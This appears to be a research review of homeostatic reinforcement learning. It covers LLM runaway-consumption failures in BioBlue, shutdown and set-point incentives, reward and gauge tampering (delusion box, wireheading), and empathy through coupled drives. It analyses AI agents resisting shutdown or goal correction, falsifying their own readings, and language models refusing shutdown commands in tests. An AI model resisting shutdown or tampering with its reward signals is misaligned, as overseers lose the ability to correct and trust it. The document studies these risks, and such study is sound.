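This is fairly good news for bounded goals, because the overshoot is finite and a designer who knows T and K can correct for it. But the overshoot grows as the helpings shrink. If K is 0.1 and the bonus is still 4, the agent holds its level 20 units too high. An agent that could choose the size of its helpings would do best to take many tiny ones. Making the bonus proportional to the amount eaten would avoid this. If the bonus is 4 per unit of food, the overshoot is 2 units whatever the size of the helping.

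Safety limits treated as soft constraints can shift in the same way. Suppose the penalty is the square of the breach, and each unit of breach lets the agent do 4 points' worth of extra work. The first unit adds 1 point to the penalty, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, so the agent breaks the limit by two units. Pihlakas allows for treating some safety objectives as hard constraints on performance, which would rule out this trade-off.

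The overeating model stays bounded because the food that earns the bonus also fills the store. Gold coins don't fill any store, so an agent that earns a point per coin will break off to eat and drink, then go back to collecting coins for as long as it runs. Pihlakas accepts that such goals have no natural limit and proposes diminishing returns for them instead. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the number of coins, an agent with 100 coins gains only about 0.01 from the next one, so a small penalty for effort is enough to stop it.

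A logarithmic reward also encourages balance. Ten gold and ten silver coins give a total of 4.61, while nineteen gold and one silver give 2.94, although a linear reward would treat them as equal. But the gain from another coin never reaches zero, so an agent that could get more coins without giving anything up would still take them.

### Language models with two levels to hold

Even a well-designed bounded goal is only useful if the agent sticks to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do so. In the February 2026 version of the paper, each model had ten runs of 100 steps on each task. In the homeostatic tasks, the model read its internal level and replied with the number of units to consume, which could be any whole number from zero upwards.

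In *BioBlue*, the program added a random change averaging −1 to the regulated value after each reply, so a model that had overshot its target only had to wait for the value to fall. Deviations within a tolerance band of 10 carried no penalty, and the model received separate rewards for consumption and for deviation. It received these rewards as text and wasn't trained on them, so *BioBlue* only tests how well a model follows a bounded goal from a description.

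Both models mostly succeeded at regulating a single level, but with two independent levels, both sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both levels properly for about 40 steps. It then began adding to level B at almost every step, although B was already too high, and B finished 227 units above its target. In another run, the amounts it added to B rose from 15 to 20 to 25 and, with a few interruptions, on to 325. B ended 10,978 units too high. Falling by an average of one unit per step, B would have needed about 11,000 steps without additions to return to its target.

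Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report failure rates, because they wanted to classify the failures rather than rank the models. Without those rates, the results are hard to assess. Their abstract says that the failures emerge "reliably", but *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, mentions that some runs succeeded to the end.

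The published excerpts show runaway consumption in three different runs of GPT-4o mini on the two-level task, so at least three of that model's ten runs failed this way. One of these excerpts comes from the ninth sheet of a data file, and the annotated files contain only runs with failures. If each sheet holds one run, at least nine of the ten runs went wrong somehow, though that count would include mild faults. The excerpt from Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same task shows a much milder failure, in which the model kept answering with only 0 or 7 and level B drifted to about 15 units above its target.

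### Maximising or copying

GPT-4o mini's behaviour doesn't fit that of a maximiser very well, even though a runaway level suggests one. Supplies were unlimited, so a model maximising B could have asked for a million units on the first step, but GPT-4o mini went up in fives. In the excerpts from that run, it also kept level A within about 10 units of its target while B ran into the thousands. A model maximising the reward for consumption should have driven both levels up.

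The numbers look more like a series that the model was continuing. The same thing seems to happen in another *BioBlue* task, where the model divides ten units per step between two goods with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from 6 and 4 to 7 and 3, then 8 and 2, then 9 and 1. It reached 10 and 0 at step 11 and still gave that answer at step 100. GPT-4o mini went from an even split to 0 and 10 in six steps, even though its instructions included a hint that balance was beneficial. It finished with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other, when an even split would have given it 615 of each. According to Pihlakas and colleagues, the hint improved performance a good deal but didn't prevent every failure.

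A model can also consume too little because it copies its own earlier actions. In a potato-harvesting task, GPT-4o mini began repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4 and continued even after the crop had grown back to its maximum and it could have harvested more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this self-imitation drift.

The rules of the two-level task may have made copying look like maximisation. A model could not answer with a number below zero, but its answers had no upper limit. A series of answers that drifted downwards would stop at zero and look like neglect, while one that drifted upwards could keep rising and look like maximisation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report both kinds of failure.

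A revised abstract of *BioBlue*, which appeared by June 2026, favours the copying explanation. It proposes that the models increasingly base their actions on their own recent answers and less on the original instructions. It leaves open why this happens only with several objectives, which is a serious gap because a model regulating only one level also sees its previous answers and could continue them just as easily.

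Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may be responsible. If developers add up weighted scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a model can sometimes do best by maximising one and neglecting the other. This might explain why the failures involve two goals, but not why a model would first balance them correctly for 40 steps.

A simple experiment could test whether a model is copying its earlier answers or maximising. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models don't strictly need the message history for these tasks, so a researcher could delete it and show the model only its current levels and the instructions. If the runaway behaviour still appeared, copying could not be the cause. The researcher could also insert a false history in which consumption falls steadily and see whether the model continues the fall.

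There is some independent evidence that language models go off track in long tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which models run a simulated vending machine. Every model derailed in some runs, often after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the failures were not clearly connected to running out of room for the message history. But forgetting an order is a different fault from consuming 325 units of something already in excess, so Vending-Bench supports the claim about long tasks more than the claim about runaway optimisation.

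Both models in *BioBlue* date from 2024, and current models may not share their failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose work with Three Laws, a research collective that lists no repeat of the experiment on newer models among its posts up to July 2026, and there appears to be no independent replication. As a remedy, Pihlakas and Kuriakose favour training language models on homeostatic or logarithmic rewards, so that balancing several goals becomes the best strategy. *BioBlue* gave its models rewards of that shape as feedback but did not train them on those rewards, so it is still unknown whether training would make the balance last beyond the first 40 steps.

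## Self-preservation, shutdown and tampering with internal signals

People who run an AI agent need to be able to switch it off and correct its goals. Whether a homeostatic agent gains anything by staying on depends on the details of its reward, and the usual formula sometimes favours shutdown. These agents can look worrying because researchers often describe them as trying to survive.

### Self-preservation as a means and as a goal

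In *The basic AI drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made the best-known argument that AI systems will protect themselves. He argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself from harm and to acquire resources. He predicted that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself on to other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the core of the argument: a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play when it is off, so it should try to stay on.

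For the robot, staying on is only a means to playing chess, so it doesn't have to fear death or value its own existence. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Homeostatic reinforcement learning uses "drive" in a different sense.

HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that this argument treats AI too much like an evolved organism, and that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. The first objection doesn't apply, because the chess argument doesn't depend on evolution. The second is better, since a robot whose goal is to play well whenever its owner wants a game loses nothing when the owner turns it off. But a designer has to build that condition in, and Omohundro's prediction was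 about robots built without such precautions.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio recommend that an intelligent agent hold "its own meta-goal of self-preservation", which would make survival a goal in itself. This goes further than Omohundro feared in his 2008 paper, which they cite.

A chess robot whose goal is to win 100 games has no reason to resist shutdown once it has won them, or earlier if a better player takes over its remaining games. A robot whose goal is to survive would still have a reason to resist in both cases, because no task completes that goal and a replacement's survival isn't its own. An open-ended task, such as winning as many games as possible, can also give the chess robot a reason to resist shutdown indefinitely, but a designer can avoid this by choosing a task that ends.

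### What shutdown costs a homeostatic agent

The usual homeostatic reward has no term for survival. The arithmetic below applies the earlier result about death to shutdown and isn't taken from any of the researchers' papers.

Suppose γ is 0.9, reward is the fall in drive, and the agent receives nothing after shutdown. As in the cliff example, the agent is at its set point and expects foraging to raise its drive to 1 permanently. Staying on then scores −1, which is worse for the agent than the 0 it scores if somebody switches it off now.

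A survival bonus of 0.2 for every step the agent stays on adds 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2 to the score for staying on. That score is now +1, while shutdown still scores 0, so the agent now prefers to stay on. Any bonus above 0.1 a step would reverse the agent's preference in this way, and at γ = 0.99 a bonus just above 0.01 would be enough.

Hunger can also reverse the preference. If the agent starts with a drive of 4 and expects to bring it down to 1, staying on scores +3 without any bonus. In the earlier formula for discounted reward, the weights on the future drives add up to 1, so the reward for staying on is the present drive minus a weighted average of the future drives. The agent gains by staying on if it expects its drive to be lower, on average, than it is now. An agent at its set point can't reduce its drive any further, so it never gains by staying on. Charging such a robot before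 switching it off would therefore avoid giving it a reason to resist.

An agent that does better when it is off might neglect its work or misbehave to get people to turn it off. Setting reward equal to −D makes this problem worse. In the same example, staying on would score −10, and a bonus of 0.2 would only raise that to −8. An owner presumably wants an agent that has no reason to influence whether it is turned off. A penalty of 1 at shutdown would achieve this in the first example, but to set the right penalty, the designer would have to know what drive the agent expected.

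Many shutdowns are temporary. If the program bases reward on the change in drive between the start and end of a pause, a robot that is switched off with a drive of 4 and comes back fully charged receives a reward of 4. If it is switched off at its set point and its battery drains until its drive is 4, it receives a reward of -4. Its incentive to accept a pause would therefore depend on how people look after its body while it is off.

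Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a similar reversal occurs in AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. They define death as the point after which an agent perceives and does nothing. They show that for an agent that maximizes reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. A version of AIXI that already knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks death if the designer shifts the range of rewards to between −1 and 0. Drive reduction can produce both positive and negative rewards, so neither theorem establishes what a homeostatic agent would do.

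Martin and colleagues also found that the longer AIXI survives, the safer it estimates its environment to be. Because it has only ever observed itself surviving, its estimated chance of dying on its present course approaches zero, whatever the true chance is. Ordinary agents differ from AIXI in many ways, but they similarly have no experience of shutdown if nobody switches them off during training. The arithmetic above shows which behaviour training would favour if shutdowns were frequent and the agent's actions could affect them, but it is a poor guide to how a network would behave if its first shutdown came after training.

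### Where a survival bonus could come from

Few of the homeostatic designs described so far include a survival bonus. The walking robot in *HuMBLE* has one, but the four-legged animal in the nutrition study doesn't. Even Yoshida's survival reward is never positive, so if shutdown scored zero, an agent trained on it could not earn more by staying on. A designer's description of an agent as "surviving" therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it would resist shutdown.

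A task reward can give a homeostatic robot the same incentive to stay on as a survival bonus. If the robot earns a net 0.2 per step for cleaning, the calculation is identical, and the robot stays on in order to clean. This is Omohundro's argument again. Most useful homeostatic robots would probably have a task reward, because few people would buy a robot that only maintained itself. But the cleaning robot's incentive would disappear when there was nothing left to clean.

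Selection could produce resistance to shutdown even if the reward contained neither term. Suppose a designer trains 100 agents, ten of which happen to have habits that hinder shutdown. In each round, shutdown ends the runs of half the other agents but none of these ten. The designer then restores the population to 100 by copying the agents still running, in proportion to their numbers. The share with these habits rises from 10 per cent to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 per cent after four rounds, though no agent was rewarded for surviving. If the designer instead counted prompt shutdown as a success and copied the agents that achieved it, the share would fall.

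### Changing the set point

An engineer may want to change what an agent regulates instead of switching it off. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their goals from modification, because a system that evaluates the future by its current goals will usually expect those goals to be met less well if it later pursues different ones.

When a homeostatic agent's set point is changed, the agent's incentive depends on how the program scores the change. Suppose drive is the squared deviation, γ is 0.9, and the agent is at its set point of 70. On the first step, an engineer lowers the set point to 68. On the second, the agent lets its level fall to 68, where it stays. Without the change, the level would have stayed at 70 and the agent would have scored 0.

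| Set point used in the calculation | Reward on the first step | Discounted reward on the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old one throughout | 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Whichever is in force at the time | −4 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| The new one throughout | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

When an engineer changes an agent's set point, the agent's incentives depend on which set point the program uses to calculate reward. If it uses the old one throughout, an agent that plans ahead has a clear reason to prevent the change, which is Omohundro's result. If it uses whichever set point is in force at the time, drive rises suddenly when the set point changes, but the agent soon recovers most of the loss, so it has only a weak reason to resist. If it uses the new one throughout, the agent earns a reward for correcting a deviation that the engineer created, and an agent that could provoke such changes would gain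 by doing so repeatedly.

People sometimes want this kind of change. A dieter may take a drug that reduces appetite because hunger conflicts with their goal of losing weight. Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to modify their own goals. So an agent with several objectives might accept a new set point for one of them if the change helped with the others.

Changing the set point in the reward formula has no effect on a frozen network until someone retrains it. A designer who expects to change the set point could supply it as an input and vary it at random during training, in ways the agent can't influence. The network would then learn to follow whatever set point it received, and nothing in training would reward it for interfering with it. This seems better than trying to change the agent's target after training.

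Unlike an animal, which can't choose its set points, a program could have access to its own. If an agent with a drive of 16 could move its set point to its present energy level, its drive would fall to zero even though it had eaten nothing.

### When the reading and the body disagree

An agent can earn homeostatic reward without improving its body by editing a set point or by changing the reading of an internal variable. A program in a simulator can calculate reward from the true energy level, but a robot has to measure that level with a gauge, so its reward depends on what the gauge shows.

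Keramati and Gutkin's assumption that the brain judges a meal by its taste and smell creates the same gap. If H is the internal state, K is the meal's true effect and E is the estimate, then

r = D(H) − D(H + E)

while the body itself moves from H to H + K. Reward follows the estimate, and the body follows the meal.

Saccharin has a large E and a K of zero. Suppose drive is the squared deviation and an animal is four units short of energy. If each mouthful of food supplies one unit, the first four mouthfuls earn rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the deficit is gone. If the animal instead eats saccharin that tastes like the same food, every mouthful earns 7, because the animal is still four units short after each one. With γ = 0.9 and a deficit that stayed at 4, endless saccharin would be worth 70, while food could never be worth more than 16. The falling reward is supposed to make the goal bounded,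 but the reward falls only if the store actually fills up.

Water delivered straight to the stomach has the opposite problem, since K is positive and E is zero. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of the experiment with the green and yellow keys, agents that received water this way never learned to press the yellow key, so they stayed thirsty even though water was available. Keramati and Gutkin also simulated agents that received half of each portion by mouth and half through the tube. These agents learned to expect half a unit per press and pressed more slowly, but they took the same total as agents that received all their water by mouth, because they stopped when the body reached its set point.

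Keramati and Gutkin state that their proof linking reward to stability holds only if the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. An agent with a biased estimate may therefore regulate its body badly because it has learned to collect reward well.

Animals have some protection against misleading tastes. Keramati and Gutkin note that experience can correct an animal's estimate of a food until it matches the food's true value. They cite a 2012 study by Jeff Beeler and colleagues, which found that taste without nutrition does not keep food rewarding, and 2008 work by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues on food reward without taste signals. The 2008 work fits poorly with a model in which reward comes only from taste and smell, but it suggests that the body has a second source of information about what the animal has eaten.

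### Agents that rewrite their inputs

A capable agent might create false signals for itself, rather than just come across them as an animal does when it finds saccharin. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. All observations pass through the box, and the agent can program it to change them.

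They considered four idealized agents. A reinforcement learning agent uses the box to set its reward signal to the maximum, 1. If its average reward without the box is 0.5, their calculation implies that it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. A goal-seeking agent gives itself the observations that count as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions gives itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

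Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. The reinforcement learning agent already gets the maximum reward at every step, and only a change to its code can interrupt this. Under certain simplifying conditions, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to preserve itself. Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments, not theorems, and they expect the conclusion to hold beyond the special case they worked out.

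The formula for discounted reward suggests that whether a homeostatic agent would also turn into a survival machine depends on what it falsifies. An agent with a drive of 16 that fixes its energy reading at the set point receives a reward of 16 at once and nothing afterwards, however long it runs, so it would lose no reward by then being shut down. It would have a reason to resist repair, though, because a working gauge would show the true drive again and give it a reward of −16. An agent that falsifies its estimate of each meal can receive a reward of 7 at every step, which shutdown would end. A survival bonus would also restore the motive to stay on.

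Omohundro expects systems to protect the part of themselves that measures success, while Ring and Orseau expect most agents to corrupt it. Both can be right about agents with different aims. A robot that aims to have a charged battery needs an accurate gauge and should protect it, but one that aims for a high reading should change the gauge if that is easier than finding a charger. Homeostatic reward by itself doesn't determine which aim a network acquires, because the gauge reading nearly always matches the battery's charge during training.

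*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends computing an agent's success from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations, an idea the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published in 2012. A robot designed this way would estimate its true charge from all its data, including how far it had driven and how slowly its motors were turning. If it evaluated a plan to jam the battery gauge, its model would predict an empty battery, so the plan would score badly. This requires an accurate model. The page illustrates the danger of an inaccurate one with a much simpler failure than tampering, in which someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

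### Does a real body punish false readings?

A robot that jams its battery gauge at "full" will stop looking for chargers, and its battery will go flat. A defender of homeostatic robots can reply that a physical body therefore makes tampering self-defeating, but the robot's score may not reflect the flat battery.

Suppose a robot is four units short of energy, its drive is the squared deviation, and γ is 0.9. Recharging by one unit a step gives rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1, which total 14.66 after discounting. Jamming the gauge at the set point gives a reward of 16 immediately. The battery later goes flat, but this doesn't reduce the robot's total because it was already receiving zero reward. The robot therefore scores higher by jamming the gauge, even though its body fails.

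A survival bonus can make a far-sighted robot prefer recharging to jamming its gauge. If γ is 0.99, the bonus is 0.2 and the battery lasts 50 steps after the robot jams the gauge, jamming is worth about 24 and recharging about 36, because the bonus stops when the battery goes flat. But the same bonus gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown. At γ = 0.9 it doesn't prevent jamming, which is worth about 18 compared with 17 for recharging. A large penalty for running flat would be more direct, provided that something other than the jammed gauge triggered it.

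Vulnerability helps a little against tampering. If a weak battery slows the motors, a robot may be able to learn that a full battery reading is wrong when its movement is sluggish. Several independent sensors would help more, because the robot would have to falsify all of them. Animals also seem to check food in more than one way.

An agent can still falsify its reading while looking after its body, just as people who drink diet cola still eat dinner. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent changes only its reward and still receives true information about the world, so it can avoid danger as well as before. Careless tampering would harm an agent with a real body. That deterrent is useful in a simple robot, but it weakens as the agent becomes more capable.

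### Shutdown resistance without built-in needs

Some language models resist shutdown even though they have no energy level to maintain. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* describes tests in 2025 in which most models complied with shutdown commands and a few did not. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that refusal still occurred in seven newer models, though it was mostly rare. The stated reasons included unfinished work.

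Homeostasis therefore isn't necessary for resistance to shutdown. The mention of unfinished work fits Omohundro's account, in which an agent stays on in order to complete its task, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly states that a preference for continuing in its test does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective or motive.

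These results do not show whether adding needs to a capable system would make resistance to shutdown more common. Researchers could test this with fairly small agents, training one group on drive reduction alone and another with a survival bonus. They would announce shutdowns at random and give both groups a harmless way to delay them. If the arithmetic predicts behavior well, the agents without the bonus should delay shutdown when they are hungry and expect to eat, but not when they are full. Agents with a large enough bonus should delay it in both conditions.

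## Whether machines with needs would care about others

The usual homeostatic reward gives an agent no reason to feed a hungry neighbour. Some researchers nevertheless expect needs to make machines kinder. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and nine colleagues, among them Man and Damasio, argued that a machine that can model people's suffering but is not vulnerable itself may act like a sociopath. They concluded that engineers should base artificial empathy on the machine's own needs.

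### The comparison with sociopaths

Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what somebody else feels. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* defines affective empathy as being directly affected by that feeling. A successful swindler needs a lot of cognitive empathy, but affective empathy would make swindling harder. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, adds a motivational component, some inclination to help.

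Crable writes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that developers have typically tried to make language models predict emotions and respond with suitable sympathy. Human sociopaths learn to do this too, and it does little to stop them from doing harm. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

Human sociopaths get hungry and can die, so having needs is not enough to make anyone care about others, though it might still be necessary. Nerantzi cites a 2016 study in which psychopaths tolerated pain better than other people, and this insensitivity correlated with indifference to the pain of others. A correlation in humans is weak evidence that regulating an energy level would make a robot care about others. Needs also create motives for harm. A person without empathy may hurt people to get food or money, whereas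 a machine that needs nothing would hurt them mainly as a side effect of its task.

Crable treats the erratic behaviour of language models as a symptom of the same problem. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, told her that a few wrong answers to trivia questions can make ChatGPT produce "really toxic behavior". But the model also lacked needs before it received the wrong answers, so that lack can't by itself explain the change.

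### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man ran the most direct test of whether needs lead to care, a simulation in which one agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner. They modelled it on experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

Yoshida and Man trained the possessor under four conditions. In the cognitive condition, it received its partner's energy level as an input. In the affective condition, it did not see that level, but its own drive included half of its partner's:

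D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The full condition combined the two, and the remaining condition had neither. Only possessors whose drive included their partner's learned to share. This was true in the simplest simulation, on a grid and in an open field. Seeing that the partner was starving did not lead to sharing by itself. Possessors in the affective condition passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it, while those in the full condition, which also saw the partner's state, passed it more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

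At first the simulator gave the possessor its partner's exact energy level, which no animal could detect from another's body. Yoshida and Man then gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed, randomly generated network computed from the agent's energy. The possessor trained a decoder network to recover its own energy from its own expression, then used the decoder to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expression.

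On the grid, possessors that only saw their partner's expression kept both agents alive for an average of 356 steps. An unfed partner that started at its set point would last 333 steps, so these possessors hardly fed theirs. With only a shared drive and a trained decoder, the average rose to 2,147. When possessors had both the shared drive and sight, it was 2,625 if they saw the raw expression and 2,812 if they saw the decoded energy. Each average comes from 20 runs. Sharing the drive clearly helped, but the benefit of adding sight is uncertain because the margins of error for the shared drive with and without sight overlap.

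Possessors with a shared drive and an untrained decoder still averaged 1,628 steps. Yoshida and Man suggest that this is because energy on the grid is continuous. Even a random decoder's output changes with the partner's energy, so in some runs it may have changed in the right direction by luck. The results varied widely between runs, which fits this explanation.

### How much weight sharing requires

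Yoshida and Man used only one weight, 0.5, but we can calculate how much smaller it could be from the numbers in their simplest simulation. The following calculation is not theirs, and it covers only one step ahead.

Each agent is either fed or hungry. Its drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when it is fed and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, when it is hungry, a difference of about 2.9. A fed possessor that eats the food is certain to stay fed. If it passes the food instead, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the partner's drive by 2.9, which is worth w × 2.9 to the possessor, where w is the weight it gives to the partner's drive. The possessor therefore gains by sharing once w exceeds 0.1. At a weight of 0.5, feeding the partner is worth about 1.5 to the possessor, compared with the 0.29 increase in its own expected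 drive.

A possessor that can't see its partner's level has to guess whether the partner is hungry. At a weight of 0.5, passing is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 1 in 9, which fits the frequent passing in the affective condition. If both agents are hungry, the possessor gets 2.9 from eating and only 1.5 from passing, so it feeds itself first. It would put its partner first only if the weight were above 1.

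### Whether coupling requires needs

Because homeostatic reward is the fall in drive, the reward under a shared drive splits into two parts:

r = fall in own drive + w × fall in partner's drive

The part that contains w rewards the agent for its partner's welfare, and it would work just as well if the designer deleted the other part. An agent with no needs could pass food at every step because it would have no hunger of its own to satisfy. In these experiments, having needs did not by itself make agents care about their partners, and they did so because the designers added the coupling.

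Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, argues that coupling is not just a social reward under another name. Sanyal repeated the comparison with a small hand-built controller that plans ahead but doesn't learn. It scores each plan by the predicted effect on the agent's own internal state, with no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress alters that state before scoring.

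In a one-step task, an agent with an energy of 0.55 passed its food to a partner with 0.20 once the weight exceeded about 0.91. In a corridor with a hazard in the middle, a coupled agent collected food from one end and delivered it to a partner at the other on the ninth step. The agent ended with an energy of 0.605, instead of the 0.745 it would have had by eating the food, but its partner's final energy rose from 0.02 to 0.27. The agent did not help when Sanyal cut the coupling or when it received a false reading of its partner's energy.

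This agrees with Yoshida and Man's result and removes a possible confound, since the partner's death did not end the agent's run. But Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the agent's choices. The uncoupled agent therefore could not have helped, whether through learning or otherwise.

Coupling also differs less from social reward than Sanyal suggests. The controller's score subtracts 0.4 times the agent's distress, which is defined to include its partner's weighted distress, so the score depends partly on the partner's welfare.

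Needs could still help an agent learn what others feel. Yoshida and Man's possessor trained its decoder on its own energy level, and an agent with no energy level would have no such examples. A designer could instead train the decoder on people's reports of their own feelings. Nerantzi holds that understanding harm requires first-hand knowledge of pain. If that is right, an agent would need more than an energy counter. *Artificial consciousness* describes Minoru Asada's proposal to give robots a simulated nervous system for pain, from which empathy could develop.

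A useful experiment would compare a coupled agent that has needs with one that has none and earns reward only for its partner's welfare. After training both, the researcher could give the partner a new need, such as thirst. If the agent with its own needs recognised the problem sooner, that would be a reason to build needs into machines meant to care for people.

### Care as a by-product of survival

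Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* how care could develop without a designer adding a reward for it. An agent that can permanently lose the ability to act has reason to keep its options open, which they formalise as maximising its empowerment. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the agent can benefit from keeping them capable. They also argue that an agent may begin to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, because its control over its own body, like its control over them, is imperfect.

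They cite as evidence a simulation of an agent and a pet. The agent maximises the variety of paths it can take through its possible states and actions. When those states included the pet's, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move more, although it had no explicit objective to help. But including the pet's states already couples the two in a way, because the pet's movements then add to the agent's own score. Movement is also a poor measure of welfare, since a frightened animal may move a lot.

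Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite Yoshida and Man as support, but that result does not fit their argument well. The possessor let its partner starve even though its own run ended if the partner failed, probably because a reward based on drive reduction does not penalize an early end.

A small change to the reward could alter this. In the simplest simulation, a fed possessor that passes food and eats on the next step loses 0.29 in reward on average and then regains it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the net loss is about 0.003. A survival bonus of 0.01 per step would therefore be enough to make an uncoupled possessor feed a partner it could see was starving.

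An agent that keeps its partner going only because it needs the partner would have no reason to continue once it could manage alone. Christov-Moore and colleagues make their case for cooperation in settings where agents depend heavily on one another, which gives little reason to expect cooperation from a machine capable enough to do without people. They accept that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

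### How a shared drive can fail

Too much help can be as harmful as too little. On Yoshida and Man's grid, collecting a meal, delivering it and returning takes ten steps, during which the partner uses 0.03 units of energy and gains 0.1. A possessor that repeated this continuously would push its partner past the upper viability limit in about 150 steps, less than half the time the partner would take to starve. The shared drive penalises overfeeding, but this protects the partner only if the possessor accurately estimates the partner's energy.

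Shortages bring the two agents' needs into conflict. Suppose each drive is a squared deficit, each agent gives its partner's drive a weight of 0.5, and there is one unit of food. An agent three units short gains 5 by eating the food and only 4.5 by giving it to a partner five units short, so it eats. It would share if the partner were six units short. In Sanyal's corridor, weights of 0.25 or more produced helping when living used little energy, but no weight up to 1 produced helping when living used more.

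Yoshida and Man also gave both agents the same network for turning their energy level into an expression. A robot that learned to recognise its own low battery would have learned very little about how a person in pain looks, and even less about someone who hides it.

Their partner can't fake distress, because its expression always follows from its energy. A person could fake distress to get more than their share of a robot's help. The robot could also earn reward without helping. If a partner's drive is 4, has a weight of 0.5, and counts only while the partner is in view, the robot earns a reward of 2 by walking away.

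*In praise of empathic AI* (2024) notes that humans tend to avoid empathising with strangers and tire of empathising, while ChatGPT's expressions of empathy showed neither tendency. ChatGPT's kind replies are not evidence that it cares, but it also has no shared distress to escape from.

### Tests with people

No published experiment appears to have tied a robot's drive to the condition of a real person. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review from December 2025, covers research on how people react when robots seem to empathise with them, which is a different question from whether a robot's regulation depends on a person's. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) tested a homeostatic agent that uses language in only one scripted setting, and leaves open how people would treat an agent whose requests and refusals help keep it going.

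Some people would prefer a robot without needs. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven responses, about 8 per cent, favoured a robot that understands human feelings but has none of its own. One respondent wanted a companion robot to reason about emotions but to have no "feelings or any personal desires". Seven responses are weak evidence about the wider public, but these people were asking for cognitive empathy alone, a design that *Preventing antisocial robots* compares to a sociopath.
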